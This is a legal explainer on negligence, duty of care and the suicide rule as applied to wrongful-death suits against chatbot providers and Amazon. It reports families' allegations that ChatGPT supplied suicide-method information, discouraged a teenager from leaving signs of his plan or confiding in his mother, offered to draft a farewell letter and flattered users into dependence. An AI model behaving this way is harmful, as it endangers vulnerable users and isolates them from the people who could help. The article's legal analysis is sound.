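# Seller Liability and the Duty of Care of AI Chatbot Providers

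## How the law decides whether a seller must pay for harm

Seller liability is the body of law that determines when someone who supplies a product or service must pay for harm from its use. Courts developed it in cases about machines, guns and medicines. Families are now asking courts to apply it to AI chatbots, alleging in several suits that conversations with a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. The defendants are providers, meaning companies that develop a chatbot and offer it to the public. One of them is OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, meaning a chatbot for almost any task. Each suit raises the question of what a provider owed a user who came to harm.

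American courts decide whether a seller must pay for harm mostly through tort law, the largely judge-made rules that let an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan explains that these rules matter so much for AI because little regulation applies to AI models before their release, whereas tort law covers a new technology even without a new statute. The rules vary from state to state. Among the early suits Ramakrishnan lists, the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI* filed in California's state courts in 2025, while cases against Character Technologies, which runs a service for talking with invented characters, went to federal courts in Florida and Colorado. California law is therefore important here, and it is unusually explicit about how a court should reason.

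### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Most of these suits include a claim of negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care), the defendant breached that duty, the plaintiff suffered harm, and the breach caused that harm.

A household accident shows how the elements work together. In 1963 Nancy Christian knew that the porcelain handle of her bathroom tap was cracked, and she had asked for a replacement. Her guest, James Rowland, said she did not warn him about it. The handle broke in his hand and severed tendons and a nerve. Nobody disputed that the handle had injured him, but it was harder to establish that Christian owed him a duty of care, because under the older common law a host owed a social guest little more than to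 refrain from injuring him wilfully or wantonly.

The judge decides whether a duty exists, because that is a question of law, and the jury normally decides the other elements. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the pattern instruction for California trials, jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent, whether the plaintiff was harmed, and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in that harm, but not whether the defendant owed a duty. If a provider persuades the judge that it owed no duty, it defeats the negligence claim without a jury considering what happened in the conversations.

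The main issue in the California Supreme Court's *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) was which questions a judge should decide and which belong to the jury. A driver for the grocery company had stopped his truck beside an interstate to eat a snack, in an area marked for emergency parking only. A pickup veered off the road at speed and hit the trailer, killing the pickup's driver. The jury put 90 percent of the fault on him and 10 percent on the truck driver, which left his widow about $475,000 out of about $4.8 million in damages. An appeals court reversed the award, holding that the company owed no duty. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a judge deciding duty must consider a whole category of conduct, here stopping beside a freeway. It left the jury to weigh the details of the case, such as that the truck stood 16 feet from the nearest lane and that the pickup driver had probably fallen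 asleep.

Much then depends on how one describes the category. Ralphs described the duty as one not to stop near a freeway without an emergency, while the widow described it as one to take reasonable care in parking a truck. The parties to a chatbot suit can have the same dispute. A duty to prevent suicide sounds new and burdensome, while a duty to take reasonable care in designing and running a chatbot sounds like one that every business already has.

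### Three uses of foreseeability

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected that kind of harm. In California, foreseeability matters to three separate legal questions, and an argument that succeeds on one may fail on another.

Foreseeability first helps the judge decide whether a duty exists and how far it reaches. The judge asks whether this general category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause this kind of injury. The jury then uses foreseeability to decide whether the defendant breached that duty, asking how likely injury should have looked to this particular defendant. Finally, foreseeability helps the jury decide proximate cause, which is whether the injury was too remote from the conduct for the law to impose liability.

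The line between how far a duty extends and whether a harm is too remote is blurred. In *Bryant v. Glastetter*, police arrested a drunk driver at the roadside, and a passing vehicle then killed the tow-truck operator who had come for her car. The driver owed other road users a duty not to drive drunk, but the appeals court held that this duty did not extend to a death so indirectly connected with her drinking. The California Supreme Court discussed the case in *Cabral* and acknowledged a debate over whether a judge or a jury should make such a ruling.

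Evidence that a badly designed chatbot will harm some users in crisis may be enough for the judge's general inquiry into foreseeability. It is much less useful to a jury deciding whether the provider was careless toward one user in one month. Other states might leave foreseeability out of the judge's inquiry entirely. The third edition of the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of common-law rules, took that position on the ground that foreseeability depends so heavily on small facts that judges should leave it to juries unless no reasonable person could differ. Courts often adopt the Restatement's rules but need not follow them.

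### When a court makes an exception to the duty of care

California starts from a presumption against the defendant. Section 1714 of its Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their want of ordinary care. Justice Peters (1968), in *Rowland v. Christian*, the case of the cracked tap, held that courts should make an exception only where public policy clearly supports one, and listed the main considerations:

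- the foreseeability of harm to the plaintiff
- the certainty that the plaintiff suffered injury
- the closeness of the connection between the conduct and the injury
- the moral blame attached to the conduct
- the policy of preventing future harm
- the burden on the defendant, and the consequences for the community, of imposing a duty
- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance for the risk

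None of these factors justified a blanket rule that hosts owe their guests less care than shopkeepers owe customers, so the court discarded the old categories and let Rowland's suit go on. The factors also did not excuse truckers who stop beside freeways, but they do sometimes protect a seller. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) applied them to patients who had taken an older HIV drug and conceded that it was not defective. The patients claimed that the manufacturer had unreasonably delayed a drug it allegedly knew to be safer. The court held that the manufacturer owed them no duty regarding the delay. The newer drug had not yet gone through large trials or won approval, so any harm from delay depended on uncertain results and other people's decisions. A duty would also have forced companies into costly trials and distorted their research.

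A provider can borrow the argument about burdens on innovation. The argument about remoteness applies less well, because the families complain about a chatbot that was already on the market and that the user had used.

A person generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, or to protect a stranger from someone else, without a special relationship such as that between therapist and patient. But the Judicial Council of California notes that the no-rescue rule does not apply to a defendant who put the plaintiff in peril. Providers therefore have reason to describe a suicidal user as someone already in danger whom they failed to save, while families have reason to describe the chatbot's replies as part of the danger.

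### What the seller knew

The same sale can be innocent or careless depending on what the seller knew about the buyer. Lawyers distinguish several levels of knowledge, and the outcome of many seller cases depends on which level the seller had.

Actual knowledge means that the defendant knew the fact. Under section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant has "reason to know" a fact if it holds information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact, or would think it probable enough to act on. "Should know" also covers facts that the defendant would have discovered by taking reasonable care in performing a duty to another person, so it is the only one of the three standards that can require the defendant to investigate.

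In *Doe v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), the California Supreme Court drew this distinction when it interpreted "reason to know" in a statute on childhood sexual abuse. It held that the test depends on the facts the defendant already had, not on what an investigation might have found. *Unfair Standard?*, a CLM article for insurance professionals, gives the example of a school principal, who is not liable for what she would have found by secretly searching a teacher's desk or computer.

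Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they intend to die. If an employee reads the message, the company has actual knowledge. If no employee reads it but an automated system flags it as a sign of possible danger, the user's family will argue that the company had reason to know. If the message was not flagged either, the family may need the broader "should know" standard and must argue that a careful provider would have been looking for such messages. The Restatement defines "reason to know" by what a reasonable person would infer from the information they have, which does not settle how to treat unread messages on a company's servers. It holds an actor of "superior intelligence" to that higher standard, which a family might invoke against a company whose software is good at recognising distress.

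It also matters whether the seller had general knowledge that some unidentified customers would come to harm, or specific knowledge of facts that marked out a particular customer as at risk. This distinction was decisive in *Doe*, where two men alleged that a police officer had abused them in a scouting programme in the 1970s. They alleged that the Boy Scouts knew of many abusers in their organisation, and that the police knew of other officers who had abused scouts. They also described warning signs about the officer himself, such as drinking with boys at his home. The California Supreme Court found these allegations insufficient because the men had not alleged that either organisation knew, or had reason to know, of earlier unlawful sexual acts by that officer. The decision rested on the wording of a statute that extended the time for suing, so it does not set the rule for ordinary negligence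 claims. But a chatbot provider will draw the same distinction between knowing that some of its users are suicidal and knowing that a particular user was.

### How much care is reasonable

Once a duty exists, the usual standard is what a reasonably prudent person would do in like circumstances. The best-known attempt to make that more exact came from Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. A row of barges had broken loose in New York Harbor, and a tanker's propeller had punched a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon and nobody noticed the leak. Had her owner been careless too, so that it should bear part of the loss? Hand proposed to compare the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss if it happens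 (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Because the harbour was crowded and barges were constantly moving, he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless there was an excuse.

In this invented example, a provider with 10 million users could add a safety feature that detects signs of crisis and steers the conversation toward help. The feature would cost $6 million a year, or 60 cents per user, and prevent three deaths a year. P is the risk that the feature would remove, not a user's whole risk of suicide, so it is 3 in 10 million. If L is $10 million per death, P × L is $3 per user. The feature costs less than that, so leaving it out is negligent.

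But suppose the feature also cuts off two million harmless conversations a year, at a cost to users of $15 per conversation. That adds $30 million to the burden, bringing it to $3.60 per user, and leaving the feature out now looks reasonable. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main law for AI partly because it can account for a risky activity's benefits to others.

The calculation changes again when the provider has specific knowledge about which accounts are at risk. Suppose its systems have flagged 20,000 accounts, and a trained person reviewing them could prevent two of the three deaths. Within this group P is 1 in 10,000 and P × L is $1,000 per account, so a review costing $50 per account is easily worth it. Reviewing all 10 million accounts at that price would cost $500 million, far more than the $30 million of loss at stake.

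In a real case, nobody has such numbers. Justia's commentary on Hand's opinion calls the formula "somewhat misleading" because each of the three variables can be evaluated in many ways. It is hard to put a price on a life, for example, and the formula doesn't specify whose inconvenience belongs in B. It can also obscure the reason for taking a risk. As the California Supreme Court observed in *Cabral*, a truck on the shoulder is equally hazardous whether the driver stopped for an emergency or a meal, but only the emergency excuses him. The formula also addresses only breach, so a provider that fails it may still have owed no duty or caused no harm. California's jury instruction for accidents on property, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care*, instead lets jurors consider how likely and how serious the harm was, whether the defendant knew or should have known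 of the danger, and how hard it was to guard against.

### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability makes a seller liable for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* requires a plaintiff who claims negligence over a product to prove that the defendant was negligent in designing, making or supplying it. Under strict liability, the plaintiff can win against a company that took every reasonable precaution if the product was defective, so the dispute is over whether a chatbot is a product and what counts as a defect in its design. The choice between the two theories matters less if courts require a defect for both. Groban described a defect as essential to any products liability claim, in negligence or strict liability, but left open whether a drug manufacturer could ever owe a further duty. A provider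 could use that reasoning to contest a negligence claim over a chatbot that nobody has shown to be defective.

### What surviving a motion to dismiss means

A civil suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations. The defendant often replies with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the suit because the law gives no remedy even if the allegations are true. California calls this a demurrer. The judge hears no witnesses and assumes that the properly pleaded facts are true, but does not accept bare conclusions. Under *Doe*, a plaintiff cannot simply assert that the defendant "knew". But the California Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs to plead matters outside their own knowledge if they have information that leads them to believe the allegations. It also recognised that a complaint can be less detailed when the defendant knows more about the facts. Families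 who cannot see a provider's internal records will want to rely on both rules.

A family that survives the motion has shown that its story, if true, could entitle it to a remedy on at least one claim. It has not yet shown that the story is true, that the provider was careless, or that carelessness caused the death. The family gains access to discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The defendant may then seek summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Christian won summary judgment, but the Supreme Court reversed. If the claim survives this stage too, it goes to trial unless the parties settle.

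A plaintiff who gets past these stages can still lose on duty. The widow in *Cabral* had already won a verdict when the appeals court ruled that Ralphs owed her husband no duty, and the Supreme Court had to restore it. The patients suing Gilead defeated summary judgment on negligence in the trial court and won again on appeal. Then, in August 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against them six to one, which according to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules* disposed of thousands of claims.

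## The lawsuits over self-harm: what is alleged and where the cases stand

Most of the public record about these conversations comes from complaints written by the families' lawyers, and no jury has tested those complaints. They differ most in how much they allege the provider knew about the particular user.

### The first suit: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been using Character.AI, a companion chatbot (one built for emotional company). She also sued Google and Character Technologies' co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists her claims as product liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, wrongful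 death and violation of Florida's deceptive trade practices law.

The defendants moved to dismiss, arguing that the chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

Lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented Garcia. By November 2025 they had six cases pending against Character Technologies in federal courts. The Tech Justice Law Project had also used what it learned from those cases to help prepare the first suit against OpenAI. That suit concerned a general-purpose assistant, which the user had first opened for help with homework.

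### Raine v. OpenAI: seven months of conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their fullest account is in the *First Amended Complaint* by their law firm, Edelson PC.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and history. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he wrote that knowing suicide was possible calmed him. His parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. Between 22 March and 4 April he told it about four suicide attempts, and sent photographs of his injuries after two of them.

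Even by the family's account, some of ChatGPT's replies contained crisis resources or suggested that Adam reach out to someone, though the conversation then went on. Other replies allegedly discouraged him from getting help. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. It also told him it was wise, for the time being, to avoid opening up to his mother, and later offered to help him write a farewell letter. The family alleges that in the last conversation it gave him technical information about the method he then used.

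### The flags on Adam's messages

OpenAI's moderation software estimates the likelihood that a message or image contains self-harm, violence or sexual content. According to Edelson PC, the software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

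More than half of the flagged messages scored 50 percent or less, so OpenAI could argue that many of the flags were weak evidence. But a rising number of flags on one account is harder to dismiss than any single score. The family says ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that Adam was 16 and had called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". If these allegations are true, OpenAI's systems held a good deal of information about Adam, even if no employee had looked at it.

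The last photograph Adam uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, allegedly scored 0 percent for self-harm risk. OpenAI can argue from that score that its software gave no warning at the critical moment. The family can argue that the software was badly designed because it assessed the image without the months of messages that gave it context. The family also alleges that OpenAI had technology for examining whole conversations, and that applying it to Adam's "would have revealed" the warning signs. That allegation concerns what OpenAI should have known, while the 377 flags support a stronger one, that it had reason to know of the danger.

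### The design choices under attack

The suit concerns GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT when Adam used it. His parents say several of its features made him dependent on it. Its memory, which was on by default, stored personal details for use in later replies. It wrote in the first person, expressed empathy, and was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them uncritically. It also ended replies by inviting users to continue, at any hour. Adam's use grew from less than an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025.

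The family relies even more on changes to OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. It instructed ChatGPT to give users who raised mental-health topics a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It also instructed ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

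The 2022 rule, as Edelson PC reproduces it, covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Edelson PC describes this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a user who says he feels suicidal is not obviously asking for such content. The later rules also continued to forbid encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI could therefore argue that it replaced a blunt refusal with more supportive treatment, and that the worst replies broke its rules. This argument would not necessarily help it against the strict liability claims. The family also points out that Adam's messages increased sharply after the February change, but he was already in a worsening crisis, so the timing alone does not show that the change caused the increase.

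The complaint also alleges that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, cutting months of planned safety evaluation to a week. A later OpenAI document reported that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on one self-harm test when given a single prompt, but 73.5 percent in conversations with several exchanges. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Both documents date from August 2025. They support the claim that the weakness existed, but they don't establish that OpenAI knew of it before Adam died. The complaint allows that the company may have learned of it only after the launch.

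The family says OpenAI already had a way to prevent the harm. ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics or film scripts, and the family asks why it did not stop conversations about suicide in the same way. In terms of Hand's formula, they are arguing that the burden of the precaution was small. The comparison is imperfect because an abrupt refusal might leave someone in crisis without support, while refusing a request for lyrics does the user little harm. In September 2025 a group of clinicians proposed a less drastic response to suicidal thoughts, in which ChatGPT would state that it is not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

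### What the Raines claim, and how OpenAI answers

The amended complaint has seven causes of action. Two allege strict liability, for design defect and failure to warn, and two allege negligence on the same grounds. The fifth relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other two are a wrongful-death claim, which seeks compensation for the parents' own loss, and a survival action, which covers claims Adam could have brought had he lived. The Raines also want a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

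On the facts, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to seek help, that he had risk factors for suicide before he used it, and that he broke its terms of use. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and that its own response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

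The complaint partly supports OpenAI's first two points. It records several suggestions that Adam seek help and quotes a message saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. However, those suggestions do not rebut the allegation that ChatGPT also gave him information about suicide methods and advised him against confiding in his mother. His history makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but he eventually told ChatGPT about it, which adds to what OpenAI could have known. The argument about the terms of use concerns Adam's conduct and does not establish that the product was reasonably safe for a 16-year-old.

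The two sides also describe the problem differently. In a September 2025 interview, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. Edelson PC objects that he presents the issue as a failure to save people. The family says that ChatGPT took an active part in Adam's death, in which case the no-rescue rule would not apply. Altman's estimate also shows only general knowledge of the risk, not knowledge about Adam in particular.

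### Shamblin and the coordinated California cases

On 6 November 2025 the two organisations that had represented Garcia filed seven more suits against OpenAI in Los Angeles and San Francisco. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, brought one of them. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), their central allegation is that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Because he was an adult, the case tests whether the theories in *Raine* depend on the user being a child.

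The Shamblins make much the same claims as the Raines but add negligence per se, a doctrine that presumes carelessness when a defendant violates a statute. They cite California's criminal laws against manslaughter and against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Three other families also cite the suicide law, but only the Shamblins allege manslaughter in the first eight cases.

Their lawyers asked for coordination, a procedure in which one judge manages similar cases from different counties before trial. The cases remain separate and can go to separate trials. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), signed on 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for twelve cases, now known as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* or JCCP 5431. He left out a thirteenth because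 the court had received no proper notice of it. He also paused all twelve until a coordination judge took over, which barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

The plaintiffs' petition, published with the San Francisco Superior Court order, describes the first eight cases. Five concern deaths by suicide, including those of Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joe Ceccanti, 48, and Joshua Enneking, whose age the petition gives as 32 in one place and 26 in another. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, aged between 30 and 48, say that ChatGPT caused them to develop delusional disorders. All eight cases concern GPT-4o and make similar allegations about its design, so a ruling on whether that design can be defective would affect all of them. Causation varies more from case to case because it depends on what each user wrote and what else was happening in that person's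 life.

The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply. More than a year after the Raines sued, the court appears not to have ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date.

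One of the coordinated cases is about a man who killed his mother and then himself, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a parallel suit over the same deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### New private suits in 2026

In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported. The following month, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) described a San Francisco suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. Google faces a similar claim in *Gavalas v. Google*, where the plaintiff also relies on flags that the company's systems allegedly produced.

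Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, brought one of them. Tech Justice Law (2026) says Mathias had no history of mental-health problems and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversation with ChatGPT caused psychosis, from which they are recovering. The lawyers expect these cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

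Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His father alleges that after the boy mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (ancient Greek for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026). In late March 2026, Mathias allegedly asked whether he should kill himself. On 22 April, he said he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped him.

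This case differs from *Raine* in two ways. If Mathias had no earlier mental-health problems, OpenAI cannot easily attribute his death to them, although it has yet to test that claim. He also died almost eight months after the Raines sued, and after OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it was then unaware of the general danger. But the published allegations mention no flags on his account, so the family's evidence that OpenAI knew he was at risk consists mainly of what he typed.

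Other suits against OpenAI concern different harms. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a claim over medication advice, and its *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers one over a mass shooting.

### Why the states' suits are different

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced eight more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these eight as coordinated but separately filed. The same outside lawyers represent all eight states, and long passages of the complaints are identical.

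These states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds, especially when addressing parents. They cite the age rating of 12+ or 13+ that it claimed for its app, and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also argue that whistleblowers' warnings should have made the company aware of the dangers. In a second group of claims, they accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The complaints list suicide as one of many harms, alongside violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. Iowa has added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

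A family suing over an injury has to connect the company's conduct to what happened to one person. A state suing under consumer-protection law generally has to prove that the company misled the public, not that the chatbot caused any particular death. Evidence that the company knew of a general risk is therefore far more useful to a state than to a family. An internal warning that ChatGPT was dangerous for some teenagers could help prove that a public assurance of safety was misleading, even if nobody at OpenAI had heard of Adam Raine.

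The states face a different difficulty because they must identify a statement specific enough to be false. They object, for example, to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and the company can reply that such words are ordinary sales talk. A state that wins can usually obtain civil penalties and an order to change business practices, while a family wants compensation. A state's victory would not establish that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a particular user, but internal documents that emerge in the state cases could become evidence in the families' suits.

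### The main cases in December 2026

| Case | User's age | What the provider allegedly knew | Legal theories | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | 14 | That the design was dangerous for young users | Product liability, negligence, emotional distress, unjust enrichment, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; reportedly settled in January 2026 |
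| *Raine v. OpenAI* | 16 | 377 messages flagged for self-harm; his age; four suicide attempts described in chats | Strict liability and negligence (design and warnings), unfair competition, wrongful death, survival action | In JCCP 5431; no known demurrer ruling or trial date |
| *Shamblin v. OpenAI* | 23 | That GPT-4o's design was hazardous for vulnerable users | Strict liability, negligence, negligence per se, unfair business practice, wrongful death | In JCCP 5431; no known demurrer ruling or trial date |
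| *Habib v. OpenAI* | 15 | Suicidal messages from late March 2026, about four weeks before his death | Strict liability, negligence, wrongful death | Filed October 2026; among the 33 suits coordinated in San Francisco |
| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | Users in general, especially children | Whistleblowers' warnings that the products were dangerous | Mainly consumer protection, with privacy claims in some states | Filed June and October 2026 in nine state courts |

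## Whether a customer's suicide ends the seller's liability

A provider that failed to take reasonable care can still argue that the user's own decision caused the death. This argument treats the suicide as a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. American courts long treated suicide as a superseding cause almost automatically, which ended most claims before they reached a jury. In February 2026 the Washington Supreme Court declined to do so in *Scott v. Amazon*, a suit by families whose relatives had bought a lethal chemical online.

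### The old rule and its exceptions

English law once treated suicide as a felony, and the Crown confiscated the dead person's goods. In *Tate v. Canonica*, a California appeal from 1960, Justice Duniway suspected that this attitude had influenced the early American courts that refused to hold anyone else liable for a suicide. The courts themselves gave two main reasons. They considered suicide too unusual for a careless defendant to foresee, and they regarded it as a deliberate act for which only the person who died was responsible. *The Causes of Minor Suicide* (Toomey, 2024) illustrates both reasons with a railway case from 1881.

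Washington adopted its version of the rule in *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab Co.* (1930). A taxi had severely injured Harvey Arsnow. He sued the company, the case ended in a mistrial, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards. His widow claimed that the injuries had led to his death. The state's Supreme Court held that she could recover only if he had acted in delirium or frenzy, without realizing that he would probably die, or on an uncontrollable impulse from a mental condition caused by the injuries. She could not prove either.

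Courts made another exception for defendants whose job included keeping the person safe. In *Hunt v. King County* (1971), a hospital argued that it could not be liable for injuries from a patient's suicide attempt because the attempt was a superseding cause. A Washington appeals court disagreed. The hospital had known of the risk before its alleged carelessness and had a duty to guard against it, so the attempt was foreseeable. Similar reasoning can apply to psychiatrists, jailers and schools.

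The rule also suited an era of contributory negligence, when a plaintiff who was even 1 percent at fault recovered nothing. The family of someone who had deliberately ended their own life therefore had little hope of recovering damages. In 1973 Washington replaced that doctrine with comparative negligence, which reduces damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. The suicide rule survived because it was formally a rule about causation. Courts in nearly every state still applied it in 2019, with exceptions, according to the law professor Mark Geistfeld in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

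Geistfeld was reviewing *Abolishing the Suicide Rule* (Long, 2019), the best-known attack on the rule. It argued that courts should largely stop treating suicide specially and apply ordinary tort principles, as a few had begun to do. More courts have done so since. In *Bourne v. Valdes*, a malpractice case, Nevada's highest court held that a patient's suicide relieves a careless doctor of liability only if it was unforeseeable (*Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis*, 2025). South Carolina's Supreme Court has also denied that suicide always breaks the chain of causation (HPY Law, *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag Cause A Suicide?*).

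Long expected successful claims to remain rare even without the rule, because experts cannot reliably tell which people will die by suicide and an ordinary defendant could seldom foresee it. Geistfeld argued in Jotwell that this was the wrong test. A company that carelessly exposes people to a carcinogen can be liable to those who develop cancer, even though nobody could have predicted who they would be. Under Geistfeld's approach, a seller's general knowledge that its product endangers some customers can be enough to make a suicide foreseeable, while under Long's, families will usually have to show that the seller had specific knowledge about the person who died.

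### What the families alleged against Amazon

*Scott* combined two suits over the deaths of four people aged 17 to 27. Each had bought the same chemical on Amazon's website in 2020 or 2021. Their families alleged that the high-purity form the four bought had no legitimate household use, and that Amazon sold it to anyone without checking their age.

The families' main evidence that Amazon knew of the suicides begins in 2018, when bereaved parents allegedly started notifying its customer service. In 2019 the national poison-reporting system began to record a spike in such deaths, and eBay stopped listing the chemical. Etsy followed in 2020. Amazon also allegedly restricted sales in other countries to comply with their laws, and received a letter from members of Congress. In March 2021 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Amazon and one of its suppliers about the supplier's product. The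 supplier withdrew it, but Amazon kept selling other brands.

The 2018 reports from parents matter more than the agency's letter because they preceded all four sales. The letter came after three of the four people had bought the chemical, so only the family of the fourth, 17-year-old Tyler Muhleman, can use it to help show what Amazon knew before the sale.

The families also alleged that Amazon made the danger worse. They said its software recommended other items to people who viewed the chemical that would help them use it for suicide, including an instruction book. They also said Amazon sent these customers reminder emails and deleted one-star reviews in which grieving relatives warned how people were using the product. In a separate opinion in *Scott*, Justice González saw no difference between recommending the items together online and placing them side by side on a shop's shelf. He thought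 a jury could find such conduct reckless or even intentional if the families proved it.

### What the Washington Supreme Court decided

The trial court refused to dismiss the suits, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2024. The appeals court accepted that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care, but held that under *Arsnow* the company could not be liable for a suicide without a special relationship or proof that its negligence had made the act involuntary. According to Dechert (2024), a law firm, the appeals court recognised that the Supreme Court would have to decide whether its old ruling in *Arsnow* was still good law.

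On 19 February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the suits. In *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, Justice Whitener (2026) held that a seller has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable consequences of selling its product. A jury must decide whether suicide was a foreseeable consequence of these sales, and so within the scope of that duty. The court did not find that Amazon had been careless, that it had caused the deaths, or that it should have stopped selling the chemical.

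The court also did not overrule *Arsnow*. Whitener wrote that the old rule "does not control here" and relied on *Hunt*, because the families alleged that Amazon, like the hospital in *Hunt*, had known of the risk before it acted. But the hospital knew that a particular patient was suicidal, whereas Amazon allegedly knew that some of its customers were, without knowing which ones. Defence lawyers object in Reed Smith's *Scott If That Isn't Superseding Cause Then We Don't Know What Is* that the court turned a duty to a known individual into a duty to the whole world.

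The nature of the product partly answers them. If a chemical has no household use, an order for home delivery is some evidence about the person ordering it. The smaller the share of innocent buyers, the more a seller can infer about each customer from what it knows about customers in general. Opening a ChatGPT account is not similar evidence, because hundreds of millions of people have one for ordinary reasons. A provider learns from a user's messages that the user is at risk.

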